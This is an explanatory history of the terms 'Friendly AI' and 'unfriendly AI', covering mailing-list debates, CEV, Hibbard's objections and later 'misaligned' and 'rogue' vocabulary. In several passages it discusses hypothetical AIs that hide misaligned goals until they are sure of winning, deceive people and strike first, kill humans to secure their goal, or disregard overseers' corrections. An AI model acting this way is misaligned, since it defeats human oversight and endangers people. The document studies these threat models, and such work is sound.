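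The everyday word "friendly" suggests the human feelings that Yudkowsky was trying to exclude. Much of *Creating Friendly AI* argues that an AI would not feel gratitude, resentment or loyalty unless someone built these in, and Yudkowsky called AIs "ve" instead of "he" or "she" to avoid implying a human kind of mind. Powers had taken "friendly" in its everyday sense in the first week, and Yudkowsky's own phrase "because it is one's friend" had encouraged him. The capital letter was meant to distinguish the technical meaning from the everyday one, but it is lost in speech, and *Wired* mostly printed the term without it.

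The magazine also described the proposal as unconditional friendliness, "built into the AI as surely as our genes are coded into us". This is nearly the opposite of a design in which the AI treats its goals as uncertain and expects to revise them. The word "friendly" spread more easily than the theory. Bostrom had once asked for superintelligences that were "kind", but by 2003 he was writing in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that it was crucial to give them "human-friendly motivations", in lower case.

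## Unfriendly AI

Yudkowsky called the machine he wanted to build "Friendly AI", and the term soon gave rise to "unfriendly AI" for the machine he feared. Before that, he had used stock phrases. In March 1999 he told the Extropians list that he was concerned about "some first-stage transhuman running amuck", which covered enhanced humans as well as AIs. The technical meaning of "unfriendly" was much wider than its everyday meaning, though the word looks like a plain opposite of "Friendly".

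### From "unfriendlies" to "unFriendly"

The term "unfriendly" began as a joke. On 27 September 2000, 13 days after the earliest known use of "Friendly AI", J. R. Molloy joined the thread in which Yudkowsky and Zero Powers had been arguing about why an AI would want to be friendly. Molloy proposed breeding AIs and letting only the friendliest become parents: "Friendlies magnify friendliness by terminating unfriendlies." Emlyn O'Regan answered, "That's rather unfriendly!" Molloy, using "unfriendlies" to mean simply enemies, replied that people have to be unfriendly to unfriendlies to be friendly to friendlies.

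The earliest known use of "unFriendly", with a capital F, is in a post by Yudkowsky of 24 January 2001. Eugene Leitl, another subscriber, had written that any AI worth having would be uncontrollable. Yudkowsky answered that being uncontrollable has nothing to do with being friendly, since Gandhi and Martin Luther King were altruistic but neither docile nor controllable. He said Leitl would need a separate argument to show that a smart AI was "necessarily unFriendly as well as uncontrollable". Yudkowsky did not explain the spelling, and a few lines earlier he had written "friendly" without a capital.

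The capital F in "unFriendly", like the one in "Friendly", was easily lost. The contents list of the April 2001 draft that Yudkowsky posted has the heading "FAI relative to unFriendly AI". In the edition of *Creating Friendly AI* that his institute typeset years later, the same heading reads "FAI Relative to Unfriendly AI", because title case puts the capital at the start of a word.

### Unfriendly by default

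The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* defines an unFriendly action as one that violates Friendliness. It does not define an unFriendly AI as one that performs such actions. According to Yudkowsky, an AI is unFriendly if it meets either of two conditions:

1. Its makers did not design it using Friendly AI design principles.
2. It has undergone "a catastrophic failure of Friendliness".

Under the first condition, every AI is unFriendly until someone deliberately makes it Friendly, just as a surgical instrument is unsterile until someone sterilises it. This is true whatever the AI's attitude to people, and even if it has never done anything unFriendly. Every AI program in existence in 2001 was unFriendly in this sense.

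In ordinary English "unfriendly" is stronger than "not friendly". A stranger who reads a newspaper on the train is not being friendly to the other passengers, but nobody would call him unfriendly unless he scowled at them. The everyday word leaves a large middle ground between friend and enemy, and the glossary's first condition abolishes it:

| The AI | By the glossary | In everyday speech |
|---|---|---|
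| A chess program | unFriendly | neither friendly nor unfriendly |
| A helpful AI built on some other theory of safety | unFriendly | friendly |
| An AI that uses people as raw material without disliking them | unFriendly | indifferent |
| Skynet, the computer that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films | unFriendly | unfriendly |

*Creating Friendly AI* itself encouraged readers to think of the last row. Its first example of unFriendly behaviour is the "Evil Hollywood AI", meaning Skynet and the agents in *The Matrix*, and the question in its abstract is whether an AI's actions will be "safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile". The glossary gives the two conditions and then an intuitive version, in which a near-human AI starts shooting people and a more advanced one takes humanity apart for spare atoms. Violence is not part of the formal definition, but a reader who remembered only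 the examples would think that an unFriendly AI is one that attacks.

Yudkowsky (2003), in *HUMOR*, joked about the second condition, failure. He announced rules for a role-playing game in which building a Friendly AI is a skill that players test by rolling dice. Players who fail badly enough roll three ten-sided dice and look up the result in the "Friendly AI Critical Failure Table", a list of catastrophes. The first condition doesn't apply to these players, because it covers people who never tried to build a Friendly AI.

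The definition also made it easy to confuse a point about words with a prediction. If "unFriendly" only means "not built to a Friendly design", then AIs are trivially unFriendly by default, but whether they are dangerous by default depends on their goals and abilities. Leitl predicted that they would be dangerous. In June 2002 he wrote that any AI seed that managed to "go critical" was "defaulted for Blight", borrowing the name of a malevolent superintelligence in one of Vinge's novels. Yudkowsky questioned the word "defaulted". By his own glossary an AI could be unFriendly by default, but he did not accept that his project would produce a Blight by default.

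### Indifference and hatred

Much of the argument about unFriendly AI has been about whether an AI that merely didn't care about people would harm them. In January 2001, indifference could still seem a fairly mild outcome. In his web diary, *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, Goertzel (2001) agreed with Yudkowsky that AIs would probably lack human aggression and jealousy, but doubted that they would stay friendly. He thought this could happen without their developing a goal of killing humans. He expected them to find one another more interesting than people, so being friendly to humans might end up as "number 5,347 on their priority list".

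Goertzel based his argument for this drift on evolution. An AI that wants to improve might test a risky change on a copy of itself, and such copies would compete for computing power. In his experiments with genetic algorithms, which evolve solutions by variation and selection, the starting point had made little difference to where a population ended up. If more kinds of successful mind were indifferent to people than friendly to them, the population would drift towards indifference even if the first AIs were friendly. Yudkowsky replied that a Friendly AI would foresee this and either avoid copying itself or keep the Friendly part of its design unchanged in the copies. Goertzel accepted that for the first AIs able to reproduce without help, but not for "the 99'th generation after that". When someone on the same list suggested that he was talking about the end of the human race, he said not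 necessarily, since the arrival of humans had not been the end of the other primates.

*Creating Friendly AI* describes a case in which an AI's indifference is fatal. Someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. More computing power would speed up the search for a proof, so the AI turns the whole Solar System into computers, killing humanity in the process. In the glossary's version, it converts the universe, and the person who made the request is called an "(ex-)petitioner". The AI has no hostility toward the petitioner, but it can use the matter in the petitioner's body to build computers.

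In 2001 Yudkowsky treated this as an example a sceptic might use to trap anyone who tries to define Friendliness in one paragraph. A few years later he made the same thought central to his case. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", he wrote in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, adding that people are made of atoms it can use for something else. The book came out in 2008, but the line already appears in Yudkowsky (2006), a draft dated 31 August. The chapter imagines an AI that designs its own molecular machinery and can soon rearrange all the matter in the Solar System. Such an AI would not need robot armies or blackmail. The rearrangement would be fatal to people unless the AI chose it with some regard for them.

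Goertzel's picture differs mostly in how much the AI can do and how much it wants. His AIs lose interest in people and leave them more or less alone, as people do with most monkeys. Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued similarly that very intelligent AIs will be interested mainly in one another, and that humans have not exterminated the ants. In a 2016 debate on Caplan's blog, a reader quoted him and added that space would suit such machines better than Earth. Another reader replied that ants do useful work for us, whereas an AI might need nothing from people and see them as the one thing on Earth able to threaten it.

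The ant comparison works best for an AI with a limited goal. An AI whose goal is to make as much as possible of something can use both space and Earth, and if it leaves Earth alone, it gives up whatever it could have made there. That loss may be tiny, but an AI that places no value on people has no reason to accept it. The danger of indifference therefore depends on two further assumptions: that the AI's goal has no natural stopping point and that nobody can stop the AI.

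With those assumptions, "indifferent" is slightly misleading too. It suggests an accident, as when a builder pours concrete over an anthill without noticing. An AI that expects people to interfere has a reason to deceive them and strike first, and its victims would find this hard to tell from hostility. The phrase "does not hate you" rules out hatred as a motive, but not hostile behaviour. Even Yudkowsky returns to the everyday vocabulary in the same chapter, where he remarks that one defence against "hostile AI" is not to build it.

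### UFAI

The abbreviation "UFAI" was in use on the SL4 list by 1 October 2004, when Michael Wilson, a subscriber, replied to a message from Yudkowsky about whether people could escape from a UFAI by spaceship. Yudkowsky thought they could not, because if the passengers had any hope of building a Friendly AI on board, the UFAI would be more secure if it killed them. Wilson added that it would have the same reason to fear their building another UFAI, because "the paperclip optimiser does not want to compete with a wingnut optimiser". Neither man explained the abbreviation, so subscribers probably knew it already.

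A paperclip optimiser, or "paperclip maximizer", is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. It became the standard example of a UFAI because nobody could think it was acting out of spite. Wilson also tried to move away from how films portray AI, writing that the world would not end in a dramatic fight and that if the designers failed, there might be a brief moment of terror, "or more likely confusion". He thought that with enough computing power, hopeful amateurs experimenting in a basement could produce a UFAI without knowing what they were doing.

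Revisions to LessWrong's wiki entry *Unfriendly artificial intelligence* show both meanings of the term. The earliest version in LessWrong's edit history describes an Unfriendly AI as one with goals "opposed to humanity's goals". An editor then changed this to goals that make it useful for the AI to cause great harm, and added that these goals need not be antagonistic. Editors also changed "Unfriendly" to "unFriendly" and back, but not everywhere, so the settled version contains both spellings.

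This definition differs substantially from the 2001 glossary's. It requires an AI with general intelligence, the ability to do great harm and a use for doing it, so a chess program no longer counts, and neither does a helpful AI built on a rival theory. The entry makes its prediction separately. One version stated flatly that almost any powerful AI "not explicitly programmed to be benevolent to humans is lethal", and a later editor softened this to "there are strong reasons to expect" it. Separating the two is better because a reader can accept the definition and still dispute the prediction.

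The abbreviation "UFAI" at least hid the troublesome adjective "unfriendly", but it was useful only to people who already knew what it stood for, and explaining it to anyone else meant using the word.

### The exchange with Bryan Caplan

An argument in March 2016 shows how an intelligent outsider took the term. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, had named Unfriendly AI among several disasters he thought unlikely, and asked people who feared only some of them why those were more compelling than the rest. Caplan (2016) then printed Yudkowsky's answer, which asked which of four statements he denied. In short, they were:

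1. Intelligence can serve almost any goal, so AIs are not automatically nice.
2. An AI doesn't need to hate people to hurt them, because it can use their atoms.
3. AIs may become more capable very quickly, or end up far ahead of people.
4. Unfriendly AI is therefore a critical problem.

Caplan answered "Agree" to the second statement. He rejected the third, saying that Hanson had won the debate over "foom". He called "not automatically nice", in the fourth, a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or group is automatically nice. He wrote that the argument needed a stronger premise, that AIs have a real chance of being "dangerously un-nice". He found this plausible only because governments would build such AIs on purpose, and he thought these AIs no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist.

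Here Caplan seems to have slipped back into the everyday meaning of "unfriendly". One of his readers noticed that the second statement, which Caplan had just accepted, implies that people could easily make a dangerous AI by accident, without any malevolent government. Yudkowsky made the same point in a comment, asking whether Caplan thought a paperclip maximizer was not un-nice enough to be dangerous, would never become much smarter than people, or was improbable unless a government built one deliberately.

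The word "Unfriendly" does not fully explain the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Caplan. Yudkowsky also used "nice" in his first and last statements, and Caplan only reversed the word. A better adjective would not have settled the matter, because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Someone who expects gradual improvement and many competing systems can understand that a paperclip maximizer isn't motivated by malice and still expect people to catch it in time.

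Ten months later, Caplan and Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would end the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky is to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if it has not (Caplan, 2017). Yudkowsky could gain from being right only if he was paid in advance. Caplan calls the threat "Unfriendly Artificial Intelligence" in his introduction, but Yudkowsky, who wrote the terms of the bet, used "nonaligned AI" there. In the earlier exchange, Yudkowsky had still used "Unfriendly AI" for the problem, though he also wrote that a paperclip maximizer would hide its "value disalignment" until it was sure of winning.

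### "Misaligned" and "rogue"

"Nonaligned" did not last in this sense, perhaps because it already described countries that had joined neither side in the Cold War. As "alignment" became the name of the field, "misaligned AI" largely replaced "unFriendly AI". "Misaligned" suggests malice much less than "unFriendly" does, because the metaphor comes from objects such as wheels and printed type. Its weakness is that it suggests someone tried to align the AI and made a mistake, whereas "nonaligned", like "unFriendly" in the glossary's first condition, describes an AI that nobody has got right yet.

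Writers who use "misaligned" still find the film villains hard to avoid. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, describes the threat of misaligned AI as AI systems "disempowering humans entirely" and leaving a future with little that humans value. This defines the danger by its result, without reference to motive. The next sentence compares it to the *Terminator* films, "minus the time travel and the part where humans win". Karnofsky was writing for people who, like Caplan, readily imagined humans misusing AI, but he found that many of them thought the idea of AI itself going to war with humans was comical.

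"Rogue AI" is among the successors to "unfriendly AI", but it was already in use by 2005 for what the Singularity Institute's donors feared. It can mean an AI that is indifferent to people, as it does in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), an essay by Brian Tomasik, who last revised it in 2019. His rogue AI takes control of Earth, colonises the galaxy and does very interesting science, but would "not necessarily respect human values". In everyday use, though, a rogue is a scoundrel or a dangerous animal that has left its herd, so the word implies much of the ill will that "misaligned" avoids. It also implies that the AI was once under control and broke away. That fits an AI that has failed or rebelled, but not one that does exactly what its makers built it to do, such as the machine that dismantles the Solar System to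 settle a conjecture.

Yudkowsky has since written about the danger without the word "unFriendly". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he published with Nate Soares in September 2025, has the American subtitle *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. Adding "unFriendly" to "superhuman AI" would be redundant if nobody knows how to build Friendly AI.

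## The spread of "Friendly AI" and the objections to it, 2001 to 2013

Wikipedia had an article on Friendly AI by July 2004, less than four years after the earliest known use of the term. One editor complained about a passage that compared AIs with teenagers, because he couldn't tell whether the teenager stood for the AI or for humankind. Another wrote on the article's discussion page, *Talk:Friendly artificial intelligence*, that the article was close to a candidate for deletion because it described "what is apparently one man's pet project".

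Critics were still making this objection ten years later. Others objected to the project itself, arguing that nobody could define Friendliness, prove that a machine had it, or stop companies and governments from building something else. The two kinds of objection were easy to confuse because "Friendly AI" meant both a result that almost everyone wanted and Eliezer Yudkowsky's plan for achieving it.

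### From email lists to a textbook

For the term's first few years, anyone who wanted to understand it had to read all of *Creating Friendly AI*. In June 2006 Yudkowsky offered a shorter introduction, the draft of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He called it "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI" and wanted people to link to it instead of the older document. The book, which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, came out in 2008 and gave academics a version they could cite.

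Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig cited it in the 2010 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's leading textbook. Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* reproduces the passage. In Russell and Norvig's summary, Yudkowsky wanted designers to build in friendliness from the start, while recognising that their designs might be flawed and that the robot would go on learning and changing. They concluded that AI systems needed "a system of checks and balances" and utility functions that would remain friendly through such changes. (A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the system prefers it.)

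Russell and Norvig's textbook brought the term to students who had never heard of the Extropians, but it left out some of the meaning. It explained friendliness as "a desire not to harm humans", whereas Yudkowsky's Friendly AI also had to do people good. Its phrase "checks and balances" also suggests treating the AI as an adversary, which Yudkowsky had argued against at length.

The term "Friendly AI" was in everyday use on LessWrong, but the site's explanation of it did little to help outsiders. In November 2009 a contributor, Vladimir Nesov, wrote on LessWrong Wiki's *Talk:Friendly artificial intelligence* that the article was "quite opaque" and discussed "only some arcane stuff".

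The chapter appeared again in an academic collection, *Singularity Hypotheses*, as Yudkowsky (2012), *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*. The editors printed a response by the philosopher Colin Allen, who compared Yudkowsky's advice to the stockbroker's "buy low, sell high", which is correct but of no practical use. Allen noted that the chapter cited nothing more recent than 2004, although other people had since proposed quite specific designs for well-behaved machines. He asked where someone who wanted to program a Friendly AI should begin.

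### Who would choose the values

In June 2002 Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that *Creating Friendly AI* was about the question "How can you make sure that it doesn't matter who the programmers are?" He thought that people often confused this with the question asked in films and newspapers, which is how we know that our AIs won't turn on us and kill us. He saw the programmers as stand-ins for humanity, and thought that if they gave the AI their own private morality, they would be stealing a future that belonged to everyone. Under what he called the "Law of Programmer Symmetry", they should use only a strategy that they would be comfortable seeing a different group follow.

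Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought researchers were the wrong people to worry about. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), a response to the Singularity Institute (SIAI), predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers owned by wealthy organisations, not on the $5,000 computers on researchers' desks. He expected corporations to give their AIs the goal of profit, and governments to give theirs the goal of political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement could change this, by getting governments to regulate AI and set up an agency to monitor its development.

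Hibbard also complained that the institute's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so any organisation could define them to suit itself. He pointed out that an AI could apply the 2001 definition of Friendliness only after it had understood the minds of most humans, which would take a superintelligence. The institute had set no rigorous standard for the values that should guide the AI before it reached that point.

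In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had expected any rules that Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable". He relied instead on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to handle the problem well. Hibbard thought history showed that trusting individuals' good intentions was dangerous, and he drafted an enforceable regulation when the institute asked him for one. Goertzel suggested that the real disagreement was about how fast AI would advance, because people see little time for politics if they expect a single project to make a sudden breakthrough, and plenty if they expect gradual progress.

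In 2004 Yudkowsky argued more generally that until somebody solves the technical problem, it doesn't matter what the builder of a superintelligence wants, because the machine won't do it. He compared people who argued about the AI's values to revolutionaries who plan the victory party before they have won a battle. This is a good reason to work on the technical problem first, but it doesn't answer Hibbard's objection, because the owner's wishes will matter a great deal if someone solves the problem. Hibbard was also right about who the owners would be, since the leading systems of 2026 belong to large companies with enormous computing budgets.

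### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gave a new answer to the question of whose values the AI should have. It opens with a "misleading terminology alert", in which Yudkowsky apologised for the terms "Artificial Intelligence" and "superintelligence". He thought it would be more accurate to speak of a "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process", keeping the word "Friendly" after four years of argument about it. Such a process steers the world towards a target and need not be a mind in the ordinary sense.

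Yudkowsky introduced the proposal with an example. A man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses wrongly that it is in box A and asks for box A. Someone who knows the diamond is in box B but hands over box A has done what Fred said without helping him. Yudkowsky called box A Fred's "decision" and box B his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew the facts.

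Fred may lack more than facts. Suppose he decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people, when in fact he hates Steve. But he also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a person who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition, because Fred would look back on the plan with horror if he became the person he wanted to be.

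The coherent extrapolated volition of humankind, or CEV, is the result of doing this for everyone. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then act where their wishes agreed. Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far it could trust the result:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are.
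- **Muddle** is how far they contradict one another.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as he or she is now.

In Yudkowsky's scheme, agreement depended on how strong and clear people's wishes were as well as how many shared them, so a strong and clear wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled wish of 60 per cent. Forbidding something would also require less agreement than bringing it about. He imagined an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That would be a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with cheesecake now.

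None of this specified how to write the program. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI would take its knowledge of Fred's brain and do "something complicated" with it. He also said that choosing values was easier than building a system that would hold to any chosen aim without accidentally wiping out humanity.

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, doubted that humanity's wishes would converge. A prediction of the future gives a range of possible futures, each with its own probability, and the people in one may want something different from the people in another. Yudkowsky had already proposed that if the extrapolation proved too chaotic, the attempt should "fail visibly and safely", with the AI shutting itself down or asking its programmers for help. Hibbard replied, in effect, that this was safe only for the people running the project. Someone else would then build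 a superintelligence by other means, and Yudkowsky had advised his readers not to fight over the politics.

Another of Hibbard's objections was weaker. He said that extrapolation was simply prediction, which any intelligent system must do, and that without it CEV was much like his own plan to have machines maximise long-term human happiness. But an AI that predicted Fred perfectly would conclude that he is about to ask for box A. CEV requires the AI to work out what he would ask for under conditions that may never occur, and to give that more weight than his actual request.

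### Happiness and tiny smiling faces

Hibbard had published his own plan in 2001, and Yudkowsky made it a standard example of how to get Friendly AI wrong. Like Yudkowsky, Hibbard rejected laws of the kind that Asimov had imagined. He wanted intelligent machines whose basic emotion was "unconditional love for all humans", and he described how to make them:

1. Build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
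2. Hard-wire what they have learned into more complex machines, so that human happiness acts as a reward and unhappiness as a punishment.
3. Let those machines learn to predict future human happiness, and use the predictions as values too.

This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to behave in whatever way brings it more reward.

In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky warned that an AI trained to make humans smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He named nobody, but Hibbard took this as mockery of proposals like his own. Yudkowsky made the target explicit in the 2006 chapter, where he quoted Hibbard's plan and asked whether the galaxy would end up "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". He compared it to the story of a US Army neural network that was supposed to find camouflaged tanks in photographs but had learned to tell cloudy days from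 sunny ones. He later added that the story might be apocryphal.

Hibbard objected within days of seeing the draft. He said that he had never suggested using a network like the Army's, and that in 2004 he had replaced the plan Yudkowsky quoted. He mainly complained that Yudkowsky assumed an absurdly bad version of his idea. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the smiley-face story self-contradictory because it needs an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a drawing from a human face. He attributed this to a preference for "drama over reason".

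Yudkowsky's answer depends on the difference between telling two things apart and classifying them as the programmers would. Of course a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a person, Yudkowsky wrote, but would it count only the person as an example of what it wants? He gave a made-up set of training examples, with three smiles that the programmers mark as good and twelve other things, mostly dogs and cats, that they mark as bad. At least two rules fit these examples perfectly:

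| Rule the AI has learned | The 15 training examples | 2 new human smiles | 3 smiley faces | 13 other new things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count smiling humans as good | All correct | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Count anything smile-shaped as good | All correct | Good | Good | Bad |

An AI that has learned the second rule is acting correctly by its own standards. More intelligence won't lead it to change the rule, because nothing in the new examples marks the smiley faces as wrong. Yudkowsky thought the programmers would be too late to correct it themselves. While the AI is young, it can't fill space with smiley faces, so it never does anything that would lead them to mark smiley faces as bad. Once it can, it will give their frowns little weight against an enormous number of tiny smiles.

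Hibbard answered that people constantly rely on classifying things as other people do, and that a machine could learn to do the same if it were rewarded for agreeing with humans. In his 2004 design, one part of the machine would learn what human happiness is by being rewarded when people agreed with it, and another part would learn how to bring that happiness about. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine might instead fill space with tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!"

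Hibbard had some reason to feel misread. His plan covered voices, body language and long-term happiness, so "a machine that likes smiles" is a caricature of it. By June 2006 he had also given up hard-wiring, and said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper. But the contradiction he complained of isn't there, because a machine, like a person, could know exactly what someone means by a word and still not care about it.

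Yudkowsky had shown that Hibbard's machine could go wrong, but not that it had to. Hibbard asked him to prove that reinforcement learning always leads to a failure of either intelligence or friendliness. Yudkowsky said that the reasons were general, but he offered only an example.

Yudkowsky promised to tell readers about Hibbard's objection, and the 2012 version of the chapter has a footnote with links to both sides. During the exchange, which took place five years after Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, Hibbard remarked that he surely hadn't repudiated everything in the book. Yudkowsky answered that he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard piece of probability theory. He still used the term "Friendly AI" even though he had dropped most of the theory.

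### Could anyone prove it?

By 2005 the institute hoped to prove mathematically that an AI's main goal would survive however often the AI rewrote itself. Ordinary testing looks inadequate for this. Suppose, for illustration, that each rewrite has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging the goal. The chance that the goal survives 1,000 rewrites is then

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37,

so the AI would probably end up with a different goal from the one its makers gave it. A proof that covered every rewrite would remove the problem.

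The computer scientist Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave a technical reason for doubt. In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) studied algorithms that learn to predict sequences. He found that once they pass a moderate level of complexity, any attempt to analyse them is limited by Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem shows that every consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. He concluded that this limits what we can learn about intelligent systems in general through mathematics.

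Legg's result doesn't rule out a proof about a particular AI. Programmers prove things about particular programs, and a careful designer could choose an AI that is easy to reason about. But the designer might then have to give up more powerful methods, while competitors who didn't care about proofs could keep using them. Legg raised a similar concern about strategy with Yudkowsky. He expected that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, and that anyone who tried to solve it without a concrete design would miss important things. Another reader replied that there is no point in finishing sooner unless you know that your plan will have a good outcome.

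A proof that an AI was friendly would also need a formal definition of "Friendliness". In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) cite Legg for the view that this is harder to produce than it looks, and add that moral philosophers have long struggled with the same task. (They use "AGI" for AI with abilities as broad as a human's.) If the proof also had to cover what the AI does in the world, it would need a formal description of the world, and physics doesn't yet have a complete theory.

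Yudkowsky had tried to head off this last objection in 2010. Ben Goertzel, then his colleague at the institute, had described the aim as a "provably Friendly AI" in a blog post. Yudkowsky corrected him in a comment, saying that nobody would try to prove that the AI would have good effects on the physical universe. The proof would cover only the AI's own thinking, showing that it tries to achieve a certain goal given its beliefs and keeps this property whenever it modifies itself.

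Goertzel amended his post to distinguish "internally Friendly" from "physically Friendly" AI. He imagined aliens who destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ over 1,000. An AI with perfect internal Friendliness would then get everyone killed through no fault of its own. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that an AI can be faithful to its goal and still do harm because its beliefs are wrong.

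Goertzel also disliked the wording. In a series of posts ending with *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010), he observed that much of what Yudkowsky wanted to prove had nothing to do with friendliness. An AI that keeps its goals as it rewrites itself could have the goal of making paperclips. Goertzel called such an AI "steadfast" and the overall aim "predictably beneficial AGI". He didn't think it would be very hard to make an AI steadfast if its makers fixed a few parts of the design and let it change the rest. A separate component would evaluate every possible future against the original goal, like a parent who keeps nagging a child. A Chinese friend had compared it to a traditional Chinese parent, hence the title. He thought the hard part was making sure that the component's judgments stayed good as the world changed.

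Later in 2010 Goertzel attacked what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that building advanced AI without a proof of safety would very probably end the human race. *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, a post on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, lists the reasons he thought supporters of the idea had: a mind picked at random would almost certainly not be friendly to humans, an AI with roughly human values would soon drift away from them, and a hard takeoff would leave no time to respond. Goertzel complained that he had skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for the idea, so he had to construct one himself.

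His best reply was that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. This is true, so a count of possible minds proves little by itself. An informal draft, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, answered that even people who aim at a human-like mind have to get human concepts into it, and may fail. Hibbard and Yudkowsky had already argued over this point, using smiley faces as an example.

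By 2012 Goertzel had concluded that guaranteed Friendliness was not achievable. He and Joel Pitt instead suggested nine ways to improve the odds, such as keeping the early stages of self-improvement slow, involving people closely in them, and developing advanced AI "sooner not later", before less scrupulous groups had the hardware to do it by brute force. They still wrote "Friendly" with a capital F, but they used it for an AI that promoted joy and growth and respected people's freedom to choose, without requiring proof that it would do so.

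Holden Karnofsky, then an executive at the charity evaluator GiveWell, feared that the institute might eventually turn its machine on. He argued in 2012 that any AI set to maximise a "Friendly" utility function would be extraordinarily dangerous. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* quotes him asking readers to suppose that the institute had built what it *believed* to be a Friendly AI. If that belief was wrong, people would face something vastly more intelligent than themselves. His objection is to the kind of machine and doesn't depend on what it is called.

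*Robot Ethics*, a paper subtitled "Why 'Friendly AI' Won't Work", takes almost the opposite position to Yudkowsky's. It argues that people should make artificial agents with a nature like ours and treat them as equals, so that an ethics like ours would follow. The paper concedes that this guarantees nothing, but adds that "we shouldn't expect more of ourselves than we do of God". Yudkowsky had wanted an AI that was better than humans at resisting the temptations of power, and few people would feel safe if an ordinary human had the powers he imagined.

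### What did "Friendly AI" mean?

Some of these critics meant different things by "Friendly AI". According to Goertzel and Pitt, Mark Waser argued in 2008 that Friendly AI was essentially inevitable, because greater intelligence goes with greater cooperation. He was using the term for an AI that treats people well. In 2011 he used it for Yudkowsky's plan, which he attacked in print as a form of insanity that put all of humanity's eggs in one untested basket.

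*Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, a 2012 LessWrong post, tried to clarify the term. On LessWrong, to "taboo" a word is to stop using it and say what you mean instead. Luke Muehlhauser, who by then ran the Singularity Institute, had prompted the post by remarking that Friendly AI "may be incoherent and impossible". The remark was puzzling because the institute's own web page defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humanity, which is a coherent idea.

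The writer went looking for other definitions, and found that people close to the institute were using several. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had one in a paper on "oracle AI", an AI that its makers confine to answering questions. Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon had another in a paper that also discussed "nanny AI". This was Goertzel's idea of a mildly superhuman system that would watch over humanity and hold back more dangerous technologies until people understood them better. Whether an oracle or a nanny could be a Friendly AI depends on the definition:

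| What "Friendly AI" means | Who used it | Could a safe oracle or nanny count? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI whose actions benefit humanity on the whole | The institute's web page | Yes |
| An AI designed to be of low risk | Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom | Yes |
| An AI with a stable, desirable utility function | Muehlhauser and Salamon | Yes, if it has such a function |
| An AI that carries out an ideal extrapolation of human values | Nobody in so many words, but Muehlhauser and Salamon's argument seemed to need it | No |

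Neither paper kept to its own definition. Armstrong and his co-authors wrote that anyone who could design a friendly oracle could most likely design a friendly AI too, and so would not need the oracle. This doesn't follow if "friendly" means "low risk", since an AI that only answers questions may be much easier to make safe than one that acts. The argument makes sense only if "friendly" refers to a utility function that would keep the AI safe without confinement. Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote as if oracles and nannies were not Friendly AIs, although their definition allowed for both.

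The writer worried that people might slide from the broad meaning of "Friendly AI" to the narrow one without noticing. Everyone agrees that we should build AI that benefits humanity. If the term also means an AI that carries out our extrapolated values, everyone can seem to have agreed to that too, even though nobody has yet argued for it.

Muehlhauser replied that he and Salamon had called nanny AI possibly "FAI-complete", meaning that to build one you might have to solve every problem involved in building a Friendly AI, so it would "really" be Friendly AI. The writer answered that having the skills to build a Friendly AI doesn't make everything you build with them a Friendly AI. Muehlhauser explained "incoherent" by saying that something like CEV might turn out to be the only way to make a superintelligence beneficial, and that people might never make sense of CEV. That is a reasonable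 fear about a proposed method, but he had expressed it as a doubt about the goal because "Friendly AI" meant both.

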